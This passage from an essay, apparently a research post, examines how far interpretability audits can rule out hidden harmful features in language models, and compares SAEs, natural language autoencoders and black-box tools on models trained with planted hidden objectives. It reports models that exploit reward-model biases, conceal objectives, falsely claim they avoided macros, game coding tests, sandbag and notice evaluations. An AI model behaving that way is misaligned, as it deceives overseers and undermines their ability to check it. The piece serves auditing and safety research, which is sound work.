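which means that P(H|clean) is below 1%. Meletis and colleagues describe a similar approach to disease surveillance, which weighs the probability of missing an infection by the cost of missing it.

With this threshold, the developer should hold back the model in the original example, even if the theorem is perfect. Raising P(A|H) to 0.95 changes the decision. A perfect theorem would change it only if the threshold were between 2.06% and 2.14%.

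For a clean result to lower the probability of a hidden harmful feature below 1%, the audit's miss rate must be below about 8.6%. With the other numbers unchanged, this requires P(A|H) to be at least 87%. If the audit never missed when the assumptions held, P(A|H) would still have to be at least 86%.

Running the same audit again doesn't help much either. A method that missed a feature because the model violates its assumptions will probably miss it again. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) shows that, for safety-critical software, doubt about an argument's assumptions limits how much confidence can be gained from more evidence of the same kind.

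### The assumptions have to hold in harmful models

It is easy to confuse P(A|H) with P(A), the probability that the assumptions hold in models generally. Suppose that in the original example the assumptions hold in 98% of harmless models, as well as in 70% of harmful ones. Then

P(A) = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.952.

An auditor could study many ordinary models and correctly conclude that the assumptions hold about 95% of the time. If they then used 0.95 in place of P(A|H), they would approve the release after calculating a 0.46% probability of a hidden harmful feature, when the correct figure is 2.1%.

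The gap between P(A) and P(A|H) can be even larger. All we know in general is that

P(not A|H) ≤ P(not A) / P(H).

If the assumptions fail in 5% of models and 10% of models are harmful, the assumptions could fail in as many as half of the harmful models. If only 5% of models are harmful, the assumptions could fail in all of them. So the rarer harmful models are, the less an auditor can infer from the assumptions usually holding.

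We have reason to expect harmful models to violate the assumptions more often than ordinary models do. Recovery can fail for a feature that is active only when the input contains a secret phrase, or that appears only together with another feature. More generally, a model shaped by pressure to evade inspection may not meet assumptions that hold in ordinary models.

The dependence could also go the other way. For example, heavy training on a harmful task might give a model an unusually distinct feature for it. An auditor who wants to estimate P(A|H) therefore needs evidence about harmful models in particular, which is much harder to get than evidence about models in general.

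Vets also face this kind of dependence. According to Meletis and colleagues, simple calculations assume that every animal is equally likely to be infected and equally likely to be tested, and these assumptions are usually false. If vets rarely visited the infected herds, a clean result would be weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

### When a safety argument is less reliable than its conclusion

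The reasoning behind the miss-rate formula applies to safety arguments in general. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what we should believe after reading a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that the report provides only the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A now means that the argument is sound, the probability we want is

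P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own estimate of one in a billion, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

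One in a thousand may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and papers can have serious errors without being retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. The analysis estimated the risk from a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year of operation, but it took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the reported risk.

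We can rearrange the audit example in the same way, still supposing that 98% of the harmless models meet the assumptions. Of the 8,386 models that meet them and get a clean result, 7 are harmful. An auditor who took the assumptions for granted would report a 0.08% probability of a harmful feature, or about one in 1,200. But another 351 models get a clean result without meeting the assumptions, and 180 of those are harmful. Including them raises the probability to 2.1%, about 26 times the reported figure.

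*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies this reasoning to the law, concludes that the upper bound on a collider's risk is mostly the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. An auditor can also calculate an upper bound by assuming that the audit always misses harmful features when the assumptions fail. In the example, this bound is 3.5%, which is above the 1% threshold but may be low enough for a less dangerous kind of feature.

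Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about a report can lower the probability of disaster as well as raise it. But when the report's estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. An estimate of 10% would hardly need adjusting. This matters especially for exclusion audits, which are supposed to end with a probability near zero.

Their argument may also be flawed. They reply that even someone who thinks it has only a 10% chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

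Ord and colleagues distinguish possible flaws in the background theory, the model of the particular situation and the calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age is one of their examples of a failed theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but he didn't know that radioactive decay produces more heat, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

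In an SAE audit, the theory is that activations are sparse sums of features, and the model includes conditions on how often features appear together and how many are active at once. Checking the proof by computer protects against mathematical errors, but the theory and the model can still be wrong.

### Valid arguments and sound ones

Logicians describe this limitation by distinguishing valid arguments from sound ones. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its premises could not all be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of its examples, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that all items made of gold are time-travel devices, and the conclusion is that all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid, but its premises are false, so it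 gives no reason to believe the conclusion.

If a recovery theorem is correct, the method finds the harmful feature whenever the theorem's assumptions hold. An auditor can then validly argue that the assumptions hold, so the method would have found the feature. Mathematicians can make the theorem as certain as anything in science, but the auditor's argument is sound only if the assumptions are also true.

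An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. The Brookhaven analysis relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived collisions with cosmic rays. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw that nobody had noticed. Nobody would be alive to observe a planet that had been destroyed, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. Similarly, an auditor who discovers that A is false can no longer rely on that argument for the model's safety, but hasn't learned that the model is harmful.

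The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, according to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013). If an auditor has 5% doubt about each of the seven premises an exclusion audit needs, the conclusion has a probability of at least 65%.

To be confident in the conclusion on these grounds alone, the auditor has to be very confident in every premise. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, where they studied a seven-component part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use). They needed 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the overall claim.

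But 65% is lower than the 90% probability of harmlessness the auditor in our example started with. The audit hasn't made the model look worse, because the 65% is only a lower limit. It leaves out the possibility that a premise is false and the model is harmless anyway. To get a final probability, the auditor also has to estimate how likely the model is to be harmless if a premise is false, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

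### Is a guarantee worthless if nobody can check its assumptions?

The example shows that such a guarantee can still be useful. Suppose that without the theorem, the auditor would have no reason to expect a miss rate below 60% on any model. A clean result would then leave a 6.6% probability of a harmful feature. If the auditor learns from the theorem that the method almost always works when A holds, that probability falls to 2.1%, even though A remains uncertain.

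A sceptic could object that this depends on setting P(A|H) at 0.7, which can't be justified if A can't be checked. If P(A|H) could be anything from 0 to 1, the probability after a clean result could range from 0.1% to 6.6%, so the auditor can't tell whether it is below the threshold. The sceptic is right that an auditor who assumes the worst gains nothing from the theorem.

But a developer who refuses to estimate P(A|H) still has to decide whether to release the model. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses catastrophic risks from AI, argues that risk management commonly relies on imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement. There is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options.

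Barrett and colleagues report that in interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 had a negative opinion of quantitative methods for assessing confidence and only one had a positive opinion. Barrett and colleagues used a method whose own developers say that its absolute values carry little significance, and that it is better for comparing arguments or deciding what to improve.

The miss-rate formula is also more reliable for judging which kind of miss is more common than for producing a figure like 2.1%, which we shouldn't put much weight on. If the miss rate is 1% when the assumptions hold and 60% when they fail, failed assumptions account for most of the misses unless P(A|H) is above 98%, and it would be hard to be that sure of assumptions nobody can test.

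Cryptographers have long disputed a similar kind of guarantee. Many of their systems use a hash function, a public procedure that turns a message of any length into a short, random-looking string. Security proofs often treat the function as truly random, although no real hash function is. In *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998) constructed encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a truly random function but insecure with every real function that could replace it. Their result refuted the common belief that such a proof at least rules out structural flaws in a scheme.

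However, Canetti and colleagues described their schemes as unnatural and did not claim that the schemes people use have the same problem. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The Random Oracle Model*, reviewed two decades of use and found no evidence that a scheme has a real weakness just because its proof needs the random-function assumption. So a system can be good even if the proof about it relies on a false assumption.

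A web note also called *The Random Oracle Model* takes a position in between. It interprets a random-oracle proof as ruling out only attacks that would work even if the hash function were truly random. We can interpret a recovery theorem similarly, as ruling out misses in models that meet its assumptions, so the auditor can concentrate on the models that don't.

### Is any theorem better than none?

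The opposite mistake is to prefer whichever method comes with a theorem. Koblitz and Menezes give examples from cryptography in which researchers changed a protocol to avoid the random-function assumption and introduced weaknesses that the original did not have. They had already argued, in *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), that the theorem-proof approach often has limited relevance to real security and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. If they are right, changing a system to get a stronger theorem can make the system less secure.

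The same could happen in an audit. Suppose a method has no theorem but had a 5% miss rate in tests on models where researchers had planted harmful features. If that rate applied to the model under audit, a clean result would leave a 0.58% probability of a hidden harmful feature. This is below the threshold, whereas the method with a perfect theorem left 2.06%.

The measured miss rate also depends on an assumption, since real harmful features may be harder to find than planted ones. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the tests are representative, and that the method misses 60% of harmful features if they aren't. Its overall miss rate is then

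0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%,

and a clean result leaves a probability of 1.8%. This is still slightly better than the method with the theorem, but no longer good enough for release. If the chance that the tests are representative were below about 75%, the original method with the theorem would be better. So the auditor has to compare how believable the two assumptions are. An auditor can at least investigate whether planted features resemble real ones, by planting them in different ways and seeing whether the miss rate changes.

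Bloomfield and Littlewood made a similar comparison for software such as a nuclear reactor's protection system. One argument that such software is reliable is a proof that the program matches its formal specification, which assumes that the specification captures what the engineers wanted. Another is statistical testing, which assumes that the tests are representative of real use. If they are, 4,603 tests without a failure would give 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in a thousand uses.

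In one illustration, each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the tests would give 90% confidence if they were representative. The proof alone then gives 90% confidence that the software is reliable enough, compared with 81% for the tests alone. So a proof with an uncertain assumption can be worth more than a measurement, at least when the measurement is fairly weak.

The two together give 98.1% confidence if the assumptions fail independently. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that they would, because discovering that one is false would suggest that the engineers don't understand the system well in general. In their formula, a 5% chance that both assumptions are false lowers the combined confidence to 94.5%. If the assumptions always fail together, it is 90%, no better than the proof alone.

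An auditor who combines a recovery theorem with tests on planted features should expect the two to fail together to some extent. Planted features may be unusually distinct and common in the test data, which would make them more likely than real ones to meet the theorem's conditions. The method would then do well in the tests but miss real harmful features in the same models where the theorem doesn't apply.

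## What does a guarantee add when the audit only has to find evidence?

The calculations so far concern an auditor who has found nothing. If the auditor finds something suspicious, they can usually test it by other means, and the result may matter far more than how reliable the original method was.

### From a lead to a finding

Suppose an SAE has an atom that seems to respond when a coding model is working for a particular company and is about to write insecure code. The atom is only a lead, which the auditor could follow up by asking the model to write the same programs for that company and for others, or by searching the training data for examples that would teach this behavior. If the code is insecure in 90 of 100 programs for the company and in 2 of 100 for everyone else, the developer has a problem whether or not the atom matches one of the network's true features, just as it would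 if the lead had come from an anonymous tip.

By Bayes' rule, the source of a lead matters less when the follow-up test is better. For example, if 80% of true leads pass a strong test but only 0.1% of false ones do, passing it multiplies the odds that a lead is true by 800. Passing a weak test might multiply them by only 5.

| Chance that the lead is right before the test | After passing the strong test | After passing the weak test |
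|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.7% | 21% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 83% |

With the strong test, an auditor can use a method even if nearly all of its leads are wrong. About one in a thousand false leads will pass by chance, but repeating the test on fresh prompts should eliminate most of these. An auditor using the weak test still has to know how much to trust the method, and a recovery theorem might help with that.

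### A model with a planted objective

Researchers test how well auditors can search by planting a problem in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this with four teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the planted objective.

The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the target model acquired this objective. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others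 were dangerous, such as a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew its odd behaviours all exploited errors in reward models.

Interpretability tools helped some auditors win, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools did so by helping them trace the behaviour back to the training data. Once an auditor has a document that taught the model about these preferences, it no longer matters which tool led to it.

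The SAE's usefulness depended on the data it was trained on. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but they failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may amount to a complicated search engine for incriminating text. A recovery theorem would not have helped with the second SAE, because these theorems don't cover features that are absent from the training activations.

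Ordinary text search can be very effective here. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let agents search the text of the first-stage data, the agents often searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, apparently because they expected the cause to be in that data and spent their time looking there.

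### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. They then used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

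An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Black-box tools used only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools also used its activations. Some black-box tools had "scaffolded" versions, in which another language model, rather than the agent, wrote a varied set of prompts.

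| Tools available to the agent | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded sampling of the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling, which dictates how the model's answer begins | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

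The white-box tools did best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the tools. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

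SAEs did help in one case. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Atoms for AI governance and criticism of government led it to question the model about policy until the bias became obvious. This is how a search audit is supposed to work, and the agent didn't need to know whether those atoms were correct. However, scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model.

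Better atoms would not have solved some of the other problems. One target model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The SAE found an atom for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. With honesty steering, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

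A second set of experiments also favoured black-box tools. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in a simple code, and a third gave advice that assumed the user was of a particular sex. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret.

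Dictating the start of the model's answer, for instance with "My secret is:", succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's sex, although guessing the sex would be right half the time. It worked less well for the secret word. SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into predicted words, helped less.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest a reason for this. A model can refuse to answer a direct question about its secret without retrieving the secret, so the information may be missing from the activations that the auditor examines. They also found that planted secrets can be unrealistically easy to detect. In an earlier draft, they had trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. The secrets left a bias in the activations, which made white-box tools look much better on the secret-word model than they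 did after the researchers fixed the problem.

Black-box tools don't always do better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. All these targets are also artificial, and a behaviour that arises gradually in ordinary training may be harder to find with either kind of tool. But so far, a theory of what SAEs recover doesn't seem to have given them much of an advantage in searches.

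### Naming a concept or discovering one

SAEs had already disappointed many researchers. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes two large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple methods, and reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by making SAE research a lower priority.

One of these evaluations, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used SAEs to train classifiers under difficult conditions, such as scarce data or unreliable labels. The 113 tasks included deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player. These classifiers did no better than ones that used the model's activations directly. The other evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts. Asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than looking for an SAE atom, and asking a model to write about a concept worked better than increasing the matching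 atom's activation.

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these results are less damaging than they seem, because in each task the researcher names the concept in advance. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so we shouldn't expect it to improve detection of a concept we can already describe. SAEs should be more useful when the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. For example, a researcher asking what makes people click on a headline knows what surprise is, but may not think of it as the answer until they see it among the SAE concepts that predict clicks.

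Search audits seem to fit this description, since the auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with the model. But the agents in *AuditBench* didn't know either, and SAEs gave them little help, so the distinction doesn't explain all the poor results. The agents were partly at fault, as the programming example shows. The SAEs may also have lacked atoms for the planted behaviours, because Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released them for the original Llama model a year earlier.

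One of the DeepMind researchers drew a similar distinction in an online exchange later reposted by Marks, the lead author of the auditing-game paper. The early hope was that SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally decompose the activations completely. The researcher still considered the first promising, but called it a weaker claim on its own and said the team had tested the others. Marks disagreed that the classification experiments tested whether SAEs represent concepts crisply. If the DeepMind researcher is right, the evidence counts mainly against complete decomposition, which an exclusion audit needs but a search audit doesn't.

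### Descriptions in plain English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the hidden-objective model with a new white-box method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One converts an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, but no theorem guarantees that the descriptions are true.

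Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target model without access to its training data. Agents with an NLA found the hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without one found it less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the response and read that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models.

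These success rates are low, given that the model certainly has the problem. If such an agent never raised false alarms and reported nothing, an auditor who initially saw a 10% chance of a problem would still see a chance of about 9%. The result also depended on the researchers' choice of layer. An NLA trained on a later layer described some of the individual quirks but did not mention reward models.

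The scoring was also slightly generous, because the researchers gave credit to reports that relied on the NLA's description of a quirk as a reward-model bias, even if the agent had not found the documents. They could do this because they knew the right answer. In a real audit, somebody would still have to confirm the description.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that when a natural language autoencoder (NLA) explains an activation, a good reconstruction does nothing to confirm the explanation. They imagine an NLA describing an activation as one that occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The second network may need only the mention of those words to rebuild the activation. If we replaced the rest of the description with a false statement, such as that the model is estimating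 the reader's social class, the reconstruction might be just as good.

This resembles the earlier problem with SAEs, where many sets of directions fit the same activations. Some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support the argument. Deleting true claims about the input text from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But deleting false claims on roughly the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones, as we would expect if the reconstruction rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth. The share of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training.

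Šekrst and Geld contrast this with a test by intervention. Claude Haiku 3.5 can name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers suspected that it first activates a feature for Texas. When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If their explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento. Researchers could test an NLA's claims similarly, by editing a claim and using the resulting change in the reconstruction to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a few examples. When they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished poem, along with related words such as "carrots", the model changed its rhyme about half the time.

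### What developers find before a release

Anthropic has used NLAs in its safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and the published results are mostly findings. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a native speaker of that language, often before the text contained any plausible hint of this. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Those examples explain the behavior, so an auditor no longer has to trust the NLA's output to accept the explanation.

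In another test, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an analysis with SAE features supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. This conclusion relies partly on the lack of earlier references to deception, so the report of a finding includes a small claim of absence. The SAE analysis doesn't seem to test that claim.

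A case from the Mythos Preview audit is harder to assess. The model was supposed to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Anyone can confirm from the program that the line was false, but the main evidence that the model meant to mislead whoever graded its work is the NLA's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues followed this up with a steering experiment about rewards, but they ran it on Opus 4.6 and in an artificial setting.

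The auditors had the same difficulty with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it otherwise would. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, the NLA showed signs that the model was aware in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data.

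Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed as they should. More realistic tests tended to lower the measurements, and steering the model towards thinking about tests raised them. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but point out that it might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

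They also argue that independent checks are missing for exactly the behaviours that NLAs are supposed to catch, including hidden objectives. That seems too strong, because an objective that changes what a model does can show up in its behaviour, and the documents that taught the model that objective may still be in the training data. But they are right that independent checks are missing for claims only about what a model believes or intends.

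The evaluation-awareness measurements also show why an auditor shouldn't infer much from an NLA's failure to mention something. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected evaluation awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to an explicit statement of awareness did not mention awareness.

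### One signal among several

People hope for a complete account of a model's internals partly because other methods are weak. A deceptive AI could tell its testers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its own computations would presumably be harder. Some have concluded that only interpretability can make us confident that a very advanced system is safe.

Not all interpretability researchers agree, and some have changed their minds. Those who disagree point out that their tools miss things too, that nobody has a correct answer to compare the results with, and that a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. They are more hopeful about showing that a model is misaligned than about proving that it isn't. They think interpretability should be used alongside other safeguards, such as behavioural tests and reading the reasoning a model writes before answering.

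Interpretability can be worth using to find evidence even if it is the weakest safeguard, as long as it fails on different models from the others. If behavioural tests miss 30% of harmful models and an interpretability method misses 60%, the two together miss 18% if their failures are independent. Interpretability might also improve the behavioural tests, for example by letting auditors steer a model away from treating its situation as a test.

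Defenders of a more ambitious programme reply that behaviour can't settle every question. A model that says what it believes to be true and a model that says whatever its user believes may give the same answer to every question the user gets right. Developers who can only check answers that people already know may never see the difference, even though the two models would have to compute their answers differently. Defenders also reply that future AI systems might do thousands of years' worth of interpretability research, or examine every atom of a dictionary in detail. The sceptics admit that they can't predict what this would achieve.

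The first reply is stronger, because it describes a case where an auditor could have a lead but no good way to confirm it. Still, the auditor would need to understand only one mechanism correctly to tell these two models apart, which is much less than having a complete list of features.

### Uses for a guarantee in a search

A recovery theorem could save a search auditor some time. If 2% of an SAE's leads are right, the auditor follows up 50 on average for each real finding, compared with ten if 10% are right. A guarantee that the atoms match the network's own features would remove leads that come from spurious atoms, but not those that come from misunderstanding a real feature or from an agent that takes a false confession seriously. The *AuditBench* results suggest that leads from the last two sources are common.

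A guarantee could also help auditors check each other's work. Since SAEs often learn different atoms in different runs, a second auditor may not find the atom that worried the first. In a search this is partly an advantage, because two different lists give more leads to try, and any lead the auditors confirm counts as evidence. But a regulator might want to know whether a developer's finding is reproducible before acting on it, especially if the evidence is mostly internal. Statistical identifiability would be enough for this purpose.

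The same is true when a developer compares two versions of a model. Suppose they train an SAE on each and find that the second SAE lacks 58% of the atoms in the first. Paulo and Belrose found the same difference between two SAEs trained on a single model with different seeds. Without stable features, the developer can't distinguish the effects of the new training from the effects of the seed. They could apply the old SAE to both versions instead, but it may have no atoms for what the new version has learned. Bricken and colleagues' agents failed in a similar situation, using an SAE that had not been trained on the relevant documents.

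A guarantee would matter most for findings that the auditor can't confirm independently, such as evaluation awareness. For these, the auditor may have only a weak test, as in the last column of the table of leads, so the final probability depends heavily on how reliable the method is. If a theorem justified raising the initial probability from 5% to 50%, a finding that passed the weak test would have a probability of 83% rather than 21%.

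But the auditor has to believe the theorem's assumptions to make that adjustment. Even then, the theorem couldn't establish whether the feature represents a belief about being tested or the style of the prompt.

### Why failed searches don't add up to an exclusion

When an auditor searches repeatedly for a behaviour without finding it, the failures are evidence that it is absent. That evidence grows with each search, but far more slowly than the average success rate suggests, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others.

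With chat alone, the agents of Sheshadri and colleagues found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. They found scepticism about AI regulation in just 1 of 16 runs on the model discussed earlier. Suppose a model has a hidden behaviour that is equally likely to be as hard to find as each of these. The average chance of finding it in one run is then 42%. If that were the chance in every case, ten failures in a row would happen only 0.4% of the time. The true probability is 19%:

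| Hidden behaviour as hard to find as | Chance of success in one run | Chance of ten failures |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for animal welfare | 94% | Almost zero |
| Deferring to users | 27% | 4.6% |
| Scepticism about AI regulation | 6% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 42% | 19% |

A hundred runs would probably be enough for even the hardest of these behaviours. But repetition can't help with a behaviour that the tool never reveals. If one in five harmful behaviours were of this kind, an auditor who began with a 10% suspicion that a model was harmful could never reduce it below about 2%, however many times they searched.

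Using different tools sometimes solves this. Some of the target models give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agents rarely discovered this with chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. When a scaffolded tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, the models wrote users from Anthropic, and the agents found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker training against confession.

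However, models that are hard for one tool tend to be hard for the others. The hardest models in *AuditBench* had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. On these models, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than chat alone, and the best of the twelve raised the success rate by only 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who tried all thirteen sets of tools on such a model and found nothing would have much weaker evidence than thirteen independent failures would provide.

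## What can an auditor do about an assumption that cannot be tested?

Economists, epidemiologists and cryptographers also rely on assumptions they can't test, and an auditor can borrow some of their methods for dealing with them. With neural networks, researchers can also plant a feature in a network and see whether a method finds it, or change how the network is trained.

### Stating what the conclusion depends on

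The easiest remedy is disclosure. Economists who claim that a policy had some effect have to state the assumptions they used to infer it from their data. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. Anyone making a causal claim would name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. For an SAE, the assumptions include that the dictionary matches the model's own features and omits none that affect the model's behaviour.

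Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on untestable assumptions. Six discussed them in part and four not at all. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so we can't infer from these figures how common the problem is. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers also found no dedicated sections, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

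*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers word their claims and distinguishes three kinds, each of which needs stronger evidence than the last. An associational claim is that an activation predicts that a model will refuse a request. An interventional claim is that changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a particular jailbreak would have failed if the activation had been different.

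In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half used wording that could suggest more than the method supported. For example, researchers wrote that a model "encodes" a concept when they had shown only that the concept could be predicted from the activations. The share falls from 53.5% to 47% if we excuse conventional phrases. Language models did most of the labelling. Joshi and colleagues stress that this is a finding about language and doesn't show that the results are unreliable.

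An auditor should also disclose that a recovery guarantee concerns only the representation. Even a correctly recovered feature may play no part in the model's computation, and showing that it plays a part requires an intervention.

Researchers can expose some assumptions only by running their method on something that can't have the property they are looking for. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for chance matches, and so found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could still use the model's activations to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive.

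*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating every analysis on randomised copies of the network. If the real network beats all of 20 copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, since it doesn't help when several explanations fit the real network equally well. For an earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different parts of the network that each computed it perfectly. In such cases, *Dead Salmons* advises researchers to report the whole set of explanations instead of whichever one their method happened to return.

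An auditor may not need to narrow the dictionaries that fit the activations down to one. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) defines a question as identified if every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. If the question is whether a dictionary has a feature for sabotage, and none of them has one, it doesn't matter for that question which dictionary is right. An auditor could train SAEs with many seeds and sizes and inspect them all, but this would cover only the dictionaries that training tends to find, and only the sampled inputs.

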